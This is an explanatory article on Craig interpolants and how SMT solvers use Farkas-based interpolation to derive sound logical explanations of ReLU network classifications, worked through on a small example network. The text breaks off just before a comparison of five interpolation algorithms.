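# Craig interpolation for extracting logical descriptions of neural networks and other learned functions

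## What is a Craig interpolant, and how does it separate two regions?

In mathematical logic, a Craig interpolant is a formula that separates two conditions that can never both hold. It follows from the first condition, contradicts the second, and contains only variables that appear in both. William Craig proved in 1957 that such formulas exist, and engineers have used them since 2003 to verify microprocessors and programs. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik et al., 2025) computes interpolants for trained neural networks, including one that rates a patient's risk of a heart attack from 13 medical features. The method starts from a single patient and produces a formula that might, for example, relate age to cholesterol level. The network gives the same rating to every possible patient who satisfies that formula.

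### Formulas as regions

A formula that states a condition on numeric variables picks out a region, the set of points that satisfy it. With two variables x and z, the formula x ≥ 0 picks out the right half of the plane, z ≤ 2 picks out everything on or below a horizontal line, and "x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2" picks out the overlap, a quarter-plane with its corner at (0, 2). Joining two formulas with "or" gives the union of their regions, and "not" gives the complement. A formula with 13 variables also picks out a region, in a space of 13 dimensions, though nobody can draw it. One formula implies another exactly when its region lies inside the other's, and two formulas contradict each other exactly when their regions have no point in common.

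A formula is satisfiable if some choice of values for its variables makes it true, which means its region contains at least one point. Otherwise it is unsatisfiable. The formula "x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2 and z ≥ x + 1" is satisfiable, since x = 0 and z = 1 make it true. Replacing the last part with z ≥ x + 3 makes the formula unsatisfiable, because z would have to be at least 3 and at most 2. One point is enough to show that a formula is satisfiable, but showing that it is unsatisfiable requires a proof, because there are infinitely many points to rule out.

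An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that delivers these verdicts. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes it as a solver for pure Boolean logic coupled with a solver for a particular theory. The relevant theory here is linear real arithmetic, whose formulas use "and", "or" and "not" to combine inequalities between weighted sums of real-valued variables, such as 2x − 3z ≤ 5. Products of two variables, such as x·z, are not allowed. The Boolean solver proposes a selection of inequalities that would make the whole formula true, and the arithmetic solver checks whether they have a common solution. If they do, the program returns it. If they do not, the Boolean solver excludes that selection and proposes another, until the program finds a solution or no selection remains. If none remains, the steps taken amount to a proof that the formula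 is unsatisfiable, and a solver extracts an interpolant from this proof.

### The definition

Let A and B be two formulas that contradict each other. A Craig interpolant for A and B is a formula I such that

- A implies I,
- I and B contradict each other, and
- every variable in I occurs in both A and B.

The restriction on variables does not apply to numbers, plus signs and inequality signs, because they belong to arithmetic rather than to A or B. Geometrically, A and B are two regions that do not overlap, and I is a region that contains all of A and none of B, so its boundary runs between them.

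Logicians often state this as an implication, since A and B contradict each other exactly when A implies not-B. If C stands for not-B, an interpolant is a formula I such that A implies I and I implies C. Negating B doesn't change which variables it contains, so the restriction on the interpolant's variables stays the same. Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter (2025), in *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic*, use "interpolant" only for the implication form and call the formula between two contradictory formulas a "separator". People who work on verification mostly say "interpolant" for both, and Labbaf and colleagues follow that usage.

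A Craig interpolant is a formula that lies between A and not-B in logical strength, meaning that A implies it and it implies not-B. It separates the two regions exactly, because it is true everywhere in A's region and false everywhere in B's. Despite the similar name, numerical interpolation is a different technique, which estimates a function's unknown values between known data points, for instance by drawing a line through two measurements. Craig interpolation involves no data points or estimates.

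Rümmer gives a small example that shows what the restriction on variables is for:

- A: y ≥ 1 and z ≥ x + 2y + 2
- B: x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2

A and B contradict each other. Since y is at least 1, A implies z ≥ x + 4. With x ≥ 0, this makes z at least 4, but B requires z to be at most 2. Both formulas contain x and z, but y occurs only in A. Without the restriction on variables, the definition would be useless. A itself would always be an interpolant, because it implies itself and contradicts B. With the restriction, an interpolant must use only x and z, follow from A, and contradict B.

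To find one, ask which pairs (x, z) some value of y could complete to a point of A. The smaller y is, the less A demands of z, and the smallest permitted y is 1. So the pairs are exactly those with z ≥ x + 4. This is the shadow that the three-dimensional region of A casts on the plane of x and z, and it is the interpolant that Rümmer obtains. On paper, with x running across and z running up, B fills the quarter-plane below and to the right of (0, 2), while the shadow of A fills everything on or above the slanted line through (−4, 0) and (0, 4). The space between them belongs to neither, and an interpolant may take in any part of it. Some candidates pass and others fail:

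| Candidate | Does A imply it? | Does it contradict B? | Only x and z? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | yes | yes | no, it contains y |
| z ≥ x + 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| z > x + 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| x < 0 or z > 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| z ≥ 3 | no: x = −10, y = 1, z = −6 satisfies A | yes | yes |
| z ≥ x | yes | no: x = 0, z = 1 satisfies both | yes |

The formula z ≥ x + 4 is the strongest interpolant and has the smallest region. The weakest is the negation of B, "x < 0 or z > 2". Infinitely many others lie between them.

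The condition z ≥ 3 fails, as would any condition on z alone, because A can hold for every value of z if x is low enough. No condition on x alone can work either. A relation between x and z separates A from B, so any interpolant has to express that relation, and a formula that only gives each variable its own range cannot do so.

An interpolant always exists if it may contain quantifiers such as "there is", since "there is some y for which A holds" is a statement about x and z only. But such a formula is awkward to use, because testing whether a point satisfies it means searching for a suitable y. In linear real arithmetic one can always remove the quantifier, as the shadow argument did in the example, and get a formula that anyone can test by plugging in numbers. Rümmer shows that this fails for the standard theory of arrays, a common data structure in programs, where two simple contradictory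 formulas may have no interpolant without quantifiers.

### From Craig's theorem to model checking

Craig proved that whenever one formula implies another in first-order logic, the language of "for all" and "there is", the implication has an interpolant. Ten Cate and Comer (2025) give an example in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*. Suppose that there is a cat and that every cat is big and green. Then something big is a cat or a dog. "Green" occurs only in the premise and "dog" only in the conclusion, so an interpolant can contain neither word. "Something big is a cat" is an interpolant. It omits the cats' colour, which the inference doesn't depend on.

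The engineering use of interpolants began with McMillan's *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking* (2003). Model checking automatically verifies that a system, such as a circuit, can never reach a bad state. A solver can show fairly easily that no bad state is reachable within k steps, but this doesn't rule out reaching one at step k + 1. McMillan split the solver's formula into two parts. He put the starting states and the first step into A, and all later steps and the bad state at the end into B. A and B share only the variables that describe the circuit after one step, so the interpolant is a formula about the circuit at that point. It covers every state that the circuit can reach in one step, usually along with some that it cannot, and excludes every state from which the remaining steps could lead to a bad one. The procedure then treats the covered states as new starting points and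 repeats. Once the collection of states stops growing, the circuit is safe for any number of steps. If the collection comes to include so many extra states that the solver finds a path from it to a bad state, the procedure starts again with a larger k.

McMillan used this method to verify 19 of 20 properties of a Sun microprocessor design. The standard method of the time verified none within half an hour each, and a competing method that also used a Boolean solver verified 18. The benchmark was McMillan's own, and he deliberately made it hard by removing hand-written hints about which parts of the circuit to ignore. In *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited*, Beyer, Lee and Wendler (2025) call the algorithm still state of the art for hardware after twenty years, and adapt it to software.

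For programs, the usual task is to find a loop invariant, a condition that holds however often a loop has run. Rümmer's example is a loop that computes Fibonacci numbers, starting with a = 0 and b = 1 and replacing a by b and b by a + b on each pass. The aim is to prove that the final a is never negative. Suppose we cut a two-pass run after the first pass, with A describing everything before the cut and B describing the rest of the run together with a negative result. Both "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0" and "b ≥ 1" are interpolants. If a and b are non-negative before a pass, the new values b and a + b are non-negative too, so the first interpolant holds after any further pass and proves the program correct for all runs. The second can fail after another pass, since a = −5 and b = 1 satisfy it but the next pass changes b to −4. An interpolant taken from one run is therefore a candidate loop invariant that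 a person or program still has to check.

### Interpolants as explanations

In *Interpolation as explanation* (1999), the philosophers Jaakko Hintikka and Ilpo Halonen proposed that an interpolant, put into a suitable normal form, is a kind of explanation of why a conclusion follows from a premise, because it summarises how the situations described by the premise and the conclusion interact. They also applied this idea to scientific explanation. If explaining an event means deriving it from a background theory together with facts about the situation, and if some of the concepts belong only to the theory or only to the facts, then Craig's theorem applies in two ways and gives two different explanations.

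The proposal assumes that to explain something is to deduce it, which many philosophers reject. In the stock counterexample, one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, yet the shadow does not explain the height. In *... And Away from a Theory of Explanation Itself*, a reply to a later paper by the same two authors, Hitchcock found good ideas in their work but, with counterexamples to the deductive view in mind, thought it did little to illuminate explanation in science or everyday life. No school formed around the idea, and van Benthem (2026), surveying uses of Craig's theorem and a close relative in philosophy in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, finds no coherent research programme on the theme. An interpolant gives a sufficient condition for a conclusion, but logic alone does not settle whether that condition also explains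 the conclusion.

McMillan (2020) writes in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences* that the purpose of explaining a particular case in automated reasoning is to generalize from it. The explanation therefore has to be simple, so that it does not overfit the case, and use the right vocabulary, so that it leaves out irrelevant concepts.

The earlier example illustrates both. B is still x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2, but A is now the single point x = 0, y = 1, z = 9. Because B does not contain y, an interpolant cannot contain it either, so the restricted vocabulary alone makes the result hold for every value of y. The formula "x = 0 and z = 9" is an interpolant, but it covers only the original values of x and z. The simpler formula z ≥ 3 is also an interpolant, and it covers half the plane because it leaves out the point's exact x and z values.

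The definition restricts an interpolant's vocabulary but does not require the interpolant to be simple. For example, "x = 0 and z = 9" satisfies the definition. Whether an interpolant is simple depends on how the solver finds it. Rümmer notes that proofs tend to concentrate on the relevant information, and that interpolants taken from them contain only what the solver needed. This is not guaranteed, so interpolants from real problems will probably vary considerably in how large a region they cover.

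### ReLU networks

A classifier assigns one of finitely many classes to every point of its feature space, the set of all allowed inputs, with one dimension per input feature. A neural network computes the class in layers, with each unit forming a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, each hidden unit then applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Take a network with three inputs x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 4, and two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x3) and h2 = ReLU(−x1 + x2 − x3). Its outputs are o1 = h1 − 4h2 and o2 = −h1 + 4h2, and it predicts class c1 if o1 ≥ o2 and class c2 otherwise. On these inputs 2x1 + x3 is never negative, so h1 always equals 2x1 + x3. Where x2 ≤ x1 + x3, h2 is zero and o1 = 2x1 + x3. Where x2 > x1 + x3, h2 is positive, or "on", and o1 = 6x1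 − 4x2 + 5x3. The network is therefore piecewise linear, made of two linear functions that meet without a jump along the plane x2 = x1 + x3. A network with n hidden ReLU units can have up to 2^n such pieces, one for each combination of units that are on and off, but each piece is still linear and bounded by linear inequalities. A formula of linear real arithmetic can therefore describe the whole network exactly, and the inputs that receive a given class form a region that an interpolant can help to describe.

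## How does a classifier's decision become an interpolation problem?

Interpolation needs two formulas that contradict each other. For a classifier, formula A holds only at the sample point, the input whose classification someone wants explained. Formula B holds at exactly the inputs that the network puts in a different class. No input satisfies both, so an interpolant exists. It is a formula over the input features that holds at the sample point and at no input of any other class.

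### Writing the network as a formula

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) write out such a pair of formulas for the small network with inputs x1, x2 and x3, using (1, 1, 3) as the sample point. For this input, 2x1 + x3 = 5 and −x1 + x2 − x3 = −3, so h1 = 5 and h2 = 0. The outputs are o1 = 5 and o2 = −5, so the network predicts c1.

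A is the formula "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 3". B joins three groups of constraints with "and":

- the network: h1 = (if 2x1 + x3 > 0 then 2x1 + x3 else 0), h2 = (if −x1 + x2 − x3 > 0 then −x1 + x2 − x3 else 0), o1 = h1 − 4h2, and o2 = −h1 + 4h2
- the domain: 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 4, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 4, and 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 4
- the other class: o1 < o2

The if-then-else terms encode ReLU and stay within linear real arithmetic, since "h = (if z > 0 then z else 0)" is short for "(z > 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0)". Every hidden unit therefore adds an "or" that the solver must handle.

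With more than two classes, the last group becomes a longer "or" that is true when at least one other output exceeds the output for c. To explain a prediction of c2 in the small network, the constraint would have to be o1 ≥ o2 rather than o1 > o2, because the network gives ties to c1.

B alone is satisfiable. The input (0, 4, 0) gives h1 = 0, h2 = 4, o1 = −16 and o2 = 16, which meets every constraint. Adding A makes it unsatisfiable, because A fixes the inputs, the network constraints then determine every hidden unit and output, and B requires 5 < −5, which is false. The same happens with any network and any sample point, since a network computes exactly one result for each input.

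Running the network once on the sample point would show this without a solver. The solver is useful because it produces a proof of the contradiction, and the proof may not use everything in A. With x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, the sum −x1 + x2 − x3 equals x2 − 4, which is never positive on the domain. So h2 is zero for every x2 in the domain, and a proof can omit the equation x2 = 1.

### Why every interpolant guarantees the class

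Labbaf and colleagues call a formula a space explanation of class c if the network assigns c to every point of the feature space that satisfies the formula. The points that satisfy the formula make up its impact space. Every interpolant for A and B is a space explanation of c, and its impact space contains the sample point.

Let I be an interpolant. A contains only input features, so I does too, and one can test an input against I without running the network. Since A implies I, the sample point satisfies I. The network also assigns class c to every other input in the feature space that satisfies I. Suppose it assigned one of these inputs a different class. Then the values it computes for the hidden units and outputs on that input would make every constraint in B true, so I and B would be true together, which the definition of an interpolant forbids.

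The guarantee holds only inside the feature space. In the example, the formula x1 + x3 ≥ 4 is a space explanation of c1, as a calculation below confirms. The point (1, 100, 3) satisfies the formula but would get class c2, since h2 would be 96. The formula can leave out x2 because B includes the domain bound x2 ≤ 4.

For the proof to hold, B must admit every run of the network that ends in another class, but it may also admit runs that never occur. Kolárik and colleagues note that their method can therefore handle activation functions without linear pieces by enclosing them between linear bounds. The guarantee still holds, but the bounds make B weaker, and if B no longer contradicts A, no interpolant exists. The proof also assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact, although computers round their results.

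A can be any space explanation of c, not just a single point, because every such explanation contradicts B. The resulting interpolant covers at least as much as the original explanation. Labbaf and colleagues use this to enlarge explanations from other methods.

They also move some of the sample point's equations from A to B. If x2 = 1 moves to B, leaving A as "x1 = 1 and x3 = 3", then x2 no longer occurs in A, and the interpolant must be a condition on x1 and x3 alone. Its guarantee holds only for inputs with x2 = 1, so the final explanation is the interpolant together with that equation. In a network with hundreds of features, this isolates the relation between two or three of them, but the explanation doesn't cover inputs where the other features differ from the sample.

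### How little the definition demands

A contains only input features and B contains all of them, so, unlike in Rümmer's example, every variable in A also appears in B. "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 3" therefore meets all three conditions of the definition. It is the strongest interpolant, because every interpolant must cover the sample point and this one covers nothing else. As an explanation, it amounts to saying that the network gives this input the class it does.

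The weakest interpolant covers the whole class region, the set of all inputs that receive class c. It also holds everywhere outside the feature space, because B is false there. The negation of B contains the hidden units and outputs, which are not allowed in an interpolant, but we can replace each of these with its definition in terms of the inputs. The result is the network's own computation written as a formula, followed by a comparison of the outputs. It is correct and complete, but for a large network it is about as hard to read as the list of weights.

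The converse of the soundness result also holds. Any space explanation of c that contains the sample point and uses only input features is an interpolant, because A implies it, it contradicts B, and its variables occur in both A and B. Within the feature space, the interpolants for A and B are therefore exactly the space explanations that contain the sample point, including those that other methods compute without reference to Craig interpolation.

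A proof that an explanation is sound doesn't show how much it covers, which can be anything from one point to the entire class region. When Labbaf and colleagues tried five interpolation algorithms on three datasets, one algorithm fixed every feature at the sample point's value each time, so its explanations covered only that point. Their definition of a space explanation even allows a contradictory formula such as "x1 < 1 and x1 > 2", which is sound only because it covers no inputs. Kolárik and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the formula to be satisfiable. An interpolant computed from a sample point always meets that requirement.

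### The class region of the example network

For the small network, one can work out the weakest interpolant by hand. The condition for c1, o1 ≥ o2, means h1 − 4h2 ≥ −h1 + 4h2, or simply h1 ≥ 4h2. Now h2 is the larger of 0 and −x1 + x2 − x3, so h1 ≥ 4h2 holds exactly when both h1 ≥ 0 and h1 ≥ 4(−x1 + x2 − x3) hold. The condition h1 ≥ 0 is always true. On the domain h1 equals 2x1 + x3, which turns the other condition into 2x1 + x3 ≥ −4x1 + 4x2 − 4x3. Collecting terms gives

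6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0.

The network has two linear pieces, but because it is small, a single inequality describes its class c1 exactly. In general, the boundary between classes bends where hidden units switch on or off, and an exact description may need a great many inequalities.

The feature space is a cube with edge length 4 and volume 64. Class c2 occupies a pyramid in one corner. On the face x2 = 4, class c2 contains the inputs with 6x1 + 5x3 < 16, which form a right triangle with legs 8/3 and 16/5 and an area of about 4.27. The pyramid narrows from this base to a tip at (0, 0, 0). Its volume is a third of the base area times the height of 4, or about 5.7, so c1 occupies the remaining 91% or so of the cube.

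### Lines, boxes and slanted boundaries

In logic, abduction means finding a hypothesis that, together with what one already knows, implies an observation. Here the background knowledge is the network and its domain, and the observation is the class. A survey published in 2026, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, treats every kind of explanation below as a solution to this problem, and so as a space explanation whose formula has to take a particular form. The same survey supplies the example network and three explanations of its decision at (1, 1, 3). They appear here between the two extremes:

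| Explanation | Formula | Region in the cube | Share of the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample point | x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 3 | a point | 0% |
| Abductive explanation | x1 = 1, x3 = 3 | a line segment | 0% |
| Interval explanation | 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 4, 3 ≤ x3 ≤ 4 | a box | 19% |
| Space explanation | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | a prism | 50% |
| Class region | 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 | the cube without one corner | 91% |

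Each region contains the one above it, and all five formulas are interpolants. Explanations of a real network are rarely nested like this, and two of them often overlap without either containing the other.

An abductive explanation keeps only some of the sample point's equations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) introduced the idea for classifiers in general in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*. They check a candidate by testing whether the remaining equations still contradict the model and the negated prediction. An abductive explanation is therefore an unsatisfiable core of A, a subset of A's constraints that is enough for the contradiction. They then look for a subset from which no equation can be removed without losing the contradiction. In the example, x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 together guarantee c1, but neither does so alone, because (1, 4, 0) and (0, 4,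 3) both get c2. Any two of the sample's three equations are enough, so the explanation isn't unique.

Such an explanation shows which features can be ignored while the others keep their present values, but not what happens if one of those values changes slightly. Its region has zero volume if it fixes even one continuous feature, and an input with x1 = 1.01 already lies outside. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a patient's height in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*. Knowing that any height between 1.75 m and 1.84 m leads to a prediction is more helpful than knowing that a height of exactly 1.825 m does.

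An interval explanation supplies these ranges. The one in the table allows x1 to vary over 3 units, x2 over 4 and x3 over 1, a volume of 12 out of 64. It is sound because its worst corner, with the smallest x1 and x3 and the largest x2, gives 6 − 16 + 15 = 5, which is positive.

The table's box is easy to enlarge, but the result depends on which variable we widen first. If we start from the line x1 = 1, x3 = 3 and widen x1 as far as possible, it can go down to 1/6. x3 then cannot go below 3, and the box covers 24% of the cube. If we widen x3 first, it can go down to 2, x1 then cannot go below 1, and the box covers 38%. Neither box can grow further without including an input of class c2.

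No box comes close to filling the class region. Let l1 and l3 be a box's lower limits on x1 and x3, and u2 its upper limit on x2. The box lies inside the region of c1 only if 6·l1 + 5·l3 ≥ 4·u2, and its volume is at most (4 − l1)(4 − l3)·u2. Under this constraint, the volume cannot exceed about 26.3, or 41% of the cube. A single interval explanation cannot cover the rest of class c1, which is another 50% of the cube, even with a better algorithm for computing intervals.

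The slanted formula x1 + x3 ≥ 4 does better because it lets a high value of one feature make up for a low value of the other. It is sound because it implies 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 20, and 4x2 is at most 16. The weakest sound condition on x1 and x3 alone is 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16, which covers more, at 73%. Covering more than that requires a formula that includes x2.

Izza and colleagues define a more general form, the inflated explanation. It starts from an abductive explanation and gives each of its features a set of permitted values that cannot be enlarged. The set may be a range or, for a feature such as a car's colour, a list like "red, blue or green". One of their examples is a classifier for student grades. The final score is the larger of the mark for an optional project and a weighted sum of 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. For a student with 5 in the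 quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project, the inflated explanation of the B is a quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and a project mark from 7 to 8.8.

The explanation limits the quiz mark only because it leaves the exam and homework marks free. If both were perfect, a higher quiz mark would lift the weighted sum to 9 and the grade to an A. A student with 10 in the quiz and 5 in the exam would stay below 9, but the explanation does not cover this student. The formula "the weighted sum is below 9 and the project mark is at least 7 and below 9" is also sound and does cover them. A list of separate ranges cannot express this formula because it includes a condition on a weighted sum. Research on ranges continues nonetheless. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) presents a method that finds the bounds directly by solving optimisation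 problems, but its output is still a lower and an upper bound for each feature.

Boxes also cannot express "or" between features. In a toy model from Ignatiev and colleagues, the input is a pair of integers, and the prediction is 1 if the first number is positive or the second is. The input (3, 2) has two minimal abductive explanations, one fixing the first number at 3 and the other fixing the second at 2. The full region where the model predicts 1 is L-shaped, and any single box inside it misses infinitely many points. A space explanation can contain "or", so it can describe the region exactly.

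A distance-restricted explanation fixes some features at the sample point's values and guarantees the class only for inputs within a chosen distance of that point. If distance is measured as the largest change in any one feature, the region is again a box. In the example network, no feature has to stay fixed within distance 1, and the resulting cube covers 12.5% of the feature space. Within distance 2, some inputs get class c2, but fixing x3 = 3 excludes them, although that equation alone would not be enough over the whole feature space. Such an explanation can therefore fix fewer features than an ordinary abductive one, but it does not cover inputs further away, even where the class stays the same.

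With straight-line distance, the region is a ball, cut off where it leaves the feature space. In the example, every allowed input within distance 1.9 of the sample point gets class c1. This region is also a space explanation, since the definition allows a formula in any language. But a solver for linear arithmetic could not return it as an interpolant, because the formula for a ball contains squares.

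## How does a solver read an interpolant off a proof, and why are there many?

An SMT solver's proof that A and B contradict each other has a Boolean part, which splits the problem into cases, and an arithmetic part, which refutes each case. Each case is a list of linear inequalities with no common solution. Interpolation for such a list uses Farkas' lemma.

### Adding up inequalities

By Farkas' lemma, if a finite list of linear inequalities has no solution, we can multiply each inequality by a non-negative number and add the results so that every variable cancels and a false statement such as 0 ≤ −1 remains. In matrix form, with one row of C for each inequality, Cx ≤ b has no solution exactly when some vector f ≥ 0 satisfies fᵀC = 0 and fᵀb < 0. If some of the inequalities are strict, the sum can also be 0 < 0. The entries of f are called Farkas coefficients, or weights. *Farkas-Based Tree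 Interpolation* (Asadi, Blicha and colleagues) notes that solvers get these weights from the simplex algorithm, which they already run to test whether the list has a solution.

In Rümmer's example, A consists of y ≥ 1 and z ≥ x + 2y + 2, and B consists of x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2. If y ≥ 1 has weight 2 and every other inequality has weight 1, the inequalities of A add up to z ≥ x + 4, and those of B add up to z ≤ x + 2. Together, these sums imply 4 ≤ 2.

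A's share of the sum, z ≥ x + 4, is the Farkas interpolant. The shadow of A gave the same formula earlier, but this method does not require working out which values of y are possible. *Using linear algebra in decomposition of Farkas interpolants* (Blicha, Hyvärinen and colleagues, 2021) explains why A's share always meets the definition of an interpolant. It follows from A, because adding non-negative multiples of true inequalities gives a true inequality. It contradicts B, because adding B's share to it gives a false inequality. It contains no variable private to A, because such a variable cancels in the whole sum and does not appear in B's share, so it must cancel within A's share.

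In the small network, A is "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 and x3 = 3". Each equation is a pair of inequalities, so A supplies x1 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ 1, and likewise for the other inputs. Suppose the solver is looking at the case where h2 is on. B then implies the opposite of the inequality that describes the class region of c1:

6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 < 0.

To cancel this, A needs the weights 6 on x1 ≥ 1, 4 on x2 ≤ 1 and 5 on x3 ≥ 3. Its share of the sum is

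6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 6 − 4 + 15 = 17,

and no number is both below 0 and at least 17. In the remaining case h2 is zero, so B's condition o1 < o2 would mean h1 < 0, which is impossible for a ReLU whatever the input. B refutes itself there, so this case adds no condition to the interpolant. The formula 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 is thus an interpolant for the whole problem, and it covers about 39% of the cube.

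The number 17 is the value of 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 at the sample point. When A is a single point, all of its inequalities hold with equality there, and so does any weighted sum of them. The sample point therefore always lies on the boundary of its Farkas interpolant. Raising x2 from 1 to 1.01 takes the input out of the region, although the network would still predict c1 if x2 rose to 4. As it stands, this interpolant does not give an explanation that tolerates small measurement errors in every direction.

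### Using B's share instead

The two formulas can also swap roles. If J is an interpolant for B and A, in that order, then B implies J and J contradicts A. It follows that A implies not-J and not-J contradicts B, so not-J is an interpolant for A and B. For Farkas interpolants, adding up B's inequalities and negating the result gives the dual Farkas interpolant.

In the small network, B's share is 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 < 0. Its negation, 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0, describes the entire class region of c1, which is 91% of the cube. The solver uses the same proof and weights as before but reads the interpolant from the other side. In Rümmer's example, the dual is z > x + 2, one of the valid candidates given earlier.

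A Farkas interpolant and its dual have parallel boundaries, and any parallel boundary between them also gives an interpolant. For the small network, every formula 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ t with t between 0 and 17 qualifies. Leonardo Alt used this fact to build a framework that produces infinitely many interpolants, called flexible interpolants, from one proof. The user picks one by setting a strength factor f. The University of Lugano's *LRA Interpolation*, a guide to this feature of its solver OpenSMT, describes f as a fraction from 0 up to but not including 1. At f = 0 the solver returns the Farkas interpolant, and larger values of f give weaker interpolants. In the example the threshold is t = 17(1 − f), so f = 0.5 gives 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 8.5, which covers about 70% of the cube. Asadi and colleagues reverse the scale, so that 1 gives the Farkas interpolant.

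The strength factor can shift the boundary but cannot rotate it. The coefficients 6, −4 and 5 come from the weights, which come from the proof.

### One contradiction, several proofs

The refutation above used x2 ≤ 1, which is part of A. But B contains the domain bound x2 ≤ 4, and this bound would have done as well. If x2 ≤ 4 takes over the weight 4, A contributes only x1 ≥ 1 and x3 ≥ 3, and its share becomes

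6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 21.

B's share becomes 6x1 + 5x3 < 16, so the contradiction still holds, with a smaller margin. The new Farkas interpolant, 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 21, does not involve x2 and covers about 54% of the cube, compared with 39% for the old one, 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17. Neither region contains the other. The point (1, 4, 3) satisfies only the new interpolant, since 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 is 5 there. The point (3, 0, 0) satisfies only the old one, since 6x1 + 5x3 is 18 there.

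A proof can also split the weight between the two bounds on x2, giving t to x2 ≤ 4 and 4 − t to x2 ≤ 1. A's share is then 6x1 − (4 − t)x2 + 5x3 ≥ 17 + t. Each t from 0 to 4 gives a different interpolant, with its boundary at a different angle.

Other features can drop out in the same way. If the proof uses the domain bound x1 ≥ 0 in place of x1 ≥ 1, the Farkas interpolant is 5x3 − 4x2 ≥ 11, which covers about 13% of the cube. With x3 ≥ 0 in place of x3 ≥ 3, it is 6x1 − 4x2 ≥ 2, which covers about 58%. The three proofs that each leave out one feature correspond to the sample's three minimal abductive explanations. All three are correct, but someone who sees only one of the formulas could wrongly conclude that the missing feature doesn't matter to the network, when its absence shows only that one proof did not use it.

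The solver finds one of these proofs without regard to the explanation it will yield, because the weights depend on the order in which the simplex algorithm happens to process the inequalities. Kolárik and colleagues call interpolation algorithms "blind" because they use no information about the classifier and give the user little control over the form of the result.

The solver has a further choice when a sample value is at the edge of its domain. Suppose a pixel has value 0, the lowest allowed. The inequality "pixel ≥ 0" then occurs in both A and B, and if a refutation uses it, the solver has to assign it to one side. The pixel appears in the Farkas interpolant if the solver assigns the inequality to A, but may disappear if the solver assigns it to B. Asadi and colleagues show that this choice matters in general, and they fix it once for each proof.

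### Splitting the sum

Adding up all of A's inequalities sometimes discards more information than necessary. Blicha and colleagues illustrate this with a program that starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and repeats the steps "add y to x" and "add 1 to y". To prove that x is never negative, the model checker finds that x could become negative if x + y < 0, then computes an interpolant between the starting values and that condition. The Farkas interpolant is x + y ≥ 0. This is true at the start, but by itself it does not guarantee that x + y stays non-negative after the next pass, so the checker computes another interpolant, x + 2y ≥ 0, then x + 3y ≥ 0, and so on forever. The formula "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0" is also an interpolant between the starting values and x + y < 0. If it holds before a pass, it also holds afterward, which completes the proof.

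A decomposed Farkas interpolant is a conjunction of this kind. The solver splits the weighted sum of A's inequalities into several sums, whose weights add up to the original ones, and joins the resulting inequalities with "and". The only requirement is that A's private variables cancel in every partial sum. For example, let A be u + v ≤ 0, u + w ≤ 0 and u ≥ 0, and let B be v + w ≥ 1, so that u is private to A. The weights 1, 1 and 2 give the Farkas interpolant v + w ≤ 0. The solver can split the weight 2 on u ≥ 0 equally between the other two inequalities. Then u cancels in both sums, and the interpolant is "v ≤ 0 and w ≤ 0". This implies v + w ≤ 0, because the two inequalities add up to it.

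Finding such a split is a problem in linear algebra. The weights that cancel the private variables form a vector space, and the solver needs a basis of that space made of non-negative vectors. If the space has only one dimension, no split exists, because there is just one way to cancel the private variables. The 2019 version of the algorithm could miss a split, but the 2021 version finds one in polynomial time whenever one exists. The resulting interpolant may not be the strongest. Computing the strongest one requires eliminating the private variables altogether, and with the classical method, eliminating a single variable can turn m inequalities into as many as m²/4.

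The split is trivial for a sample point, because A has no private variables and each of its inequalities can be a separate conjunct. In the small network, the decomposed interpolant for the weights 6, 4 and 5 is "x1 ≥ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 and x3 ≥ 3", a box that covers 5% of the cube. Splitting helps in the program, but here it is a drawback because it removes the trade-off between features that made the slanted formula informative.

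The solver gets the dual decomposed interpolant by applying the same idea to B's share. It splits B's sum into a conjunction and negates it, which gives a disjunction. In Rümmer's example, B splits into x ≥ 0 and z ≤ 2, so the dual decomposed interpolant is "x < 0 or z > 2", the weakest possible interpolant. In the small network, the B-side of the proof that used x2 ≤ 4 consists of that bound and the network's inequality 6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 < 0, so the dual decomposed interpolant is "6x1 − 4x2 + 5x3 ≥ 0 or x2 > 4". Since x2 never exceeds 4 in the feature space, this is again the whole class region, although the ordinary dual from the same proof, 6x1 + 5x3 ≥ 16, covers only 73% of the cube.

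### The order of strength

Labbaf and colleagues use all five algorithms to explain networks and give them the labels stronger, strong, mid, weak and weaker, with f = 0.5 for mid. This is what each of them returns for the small network:

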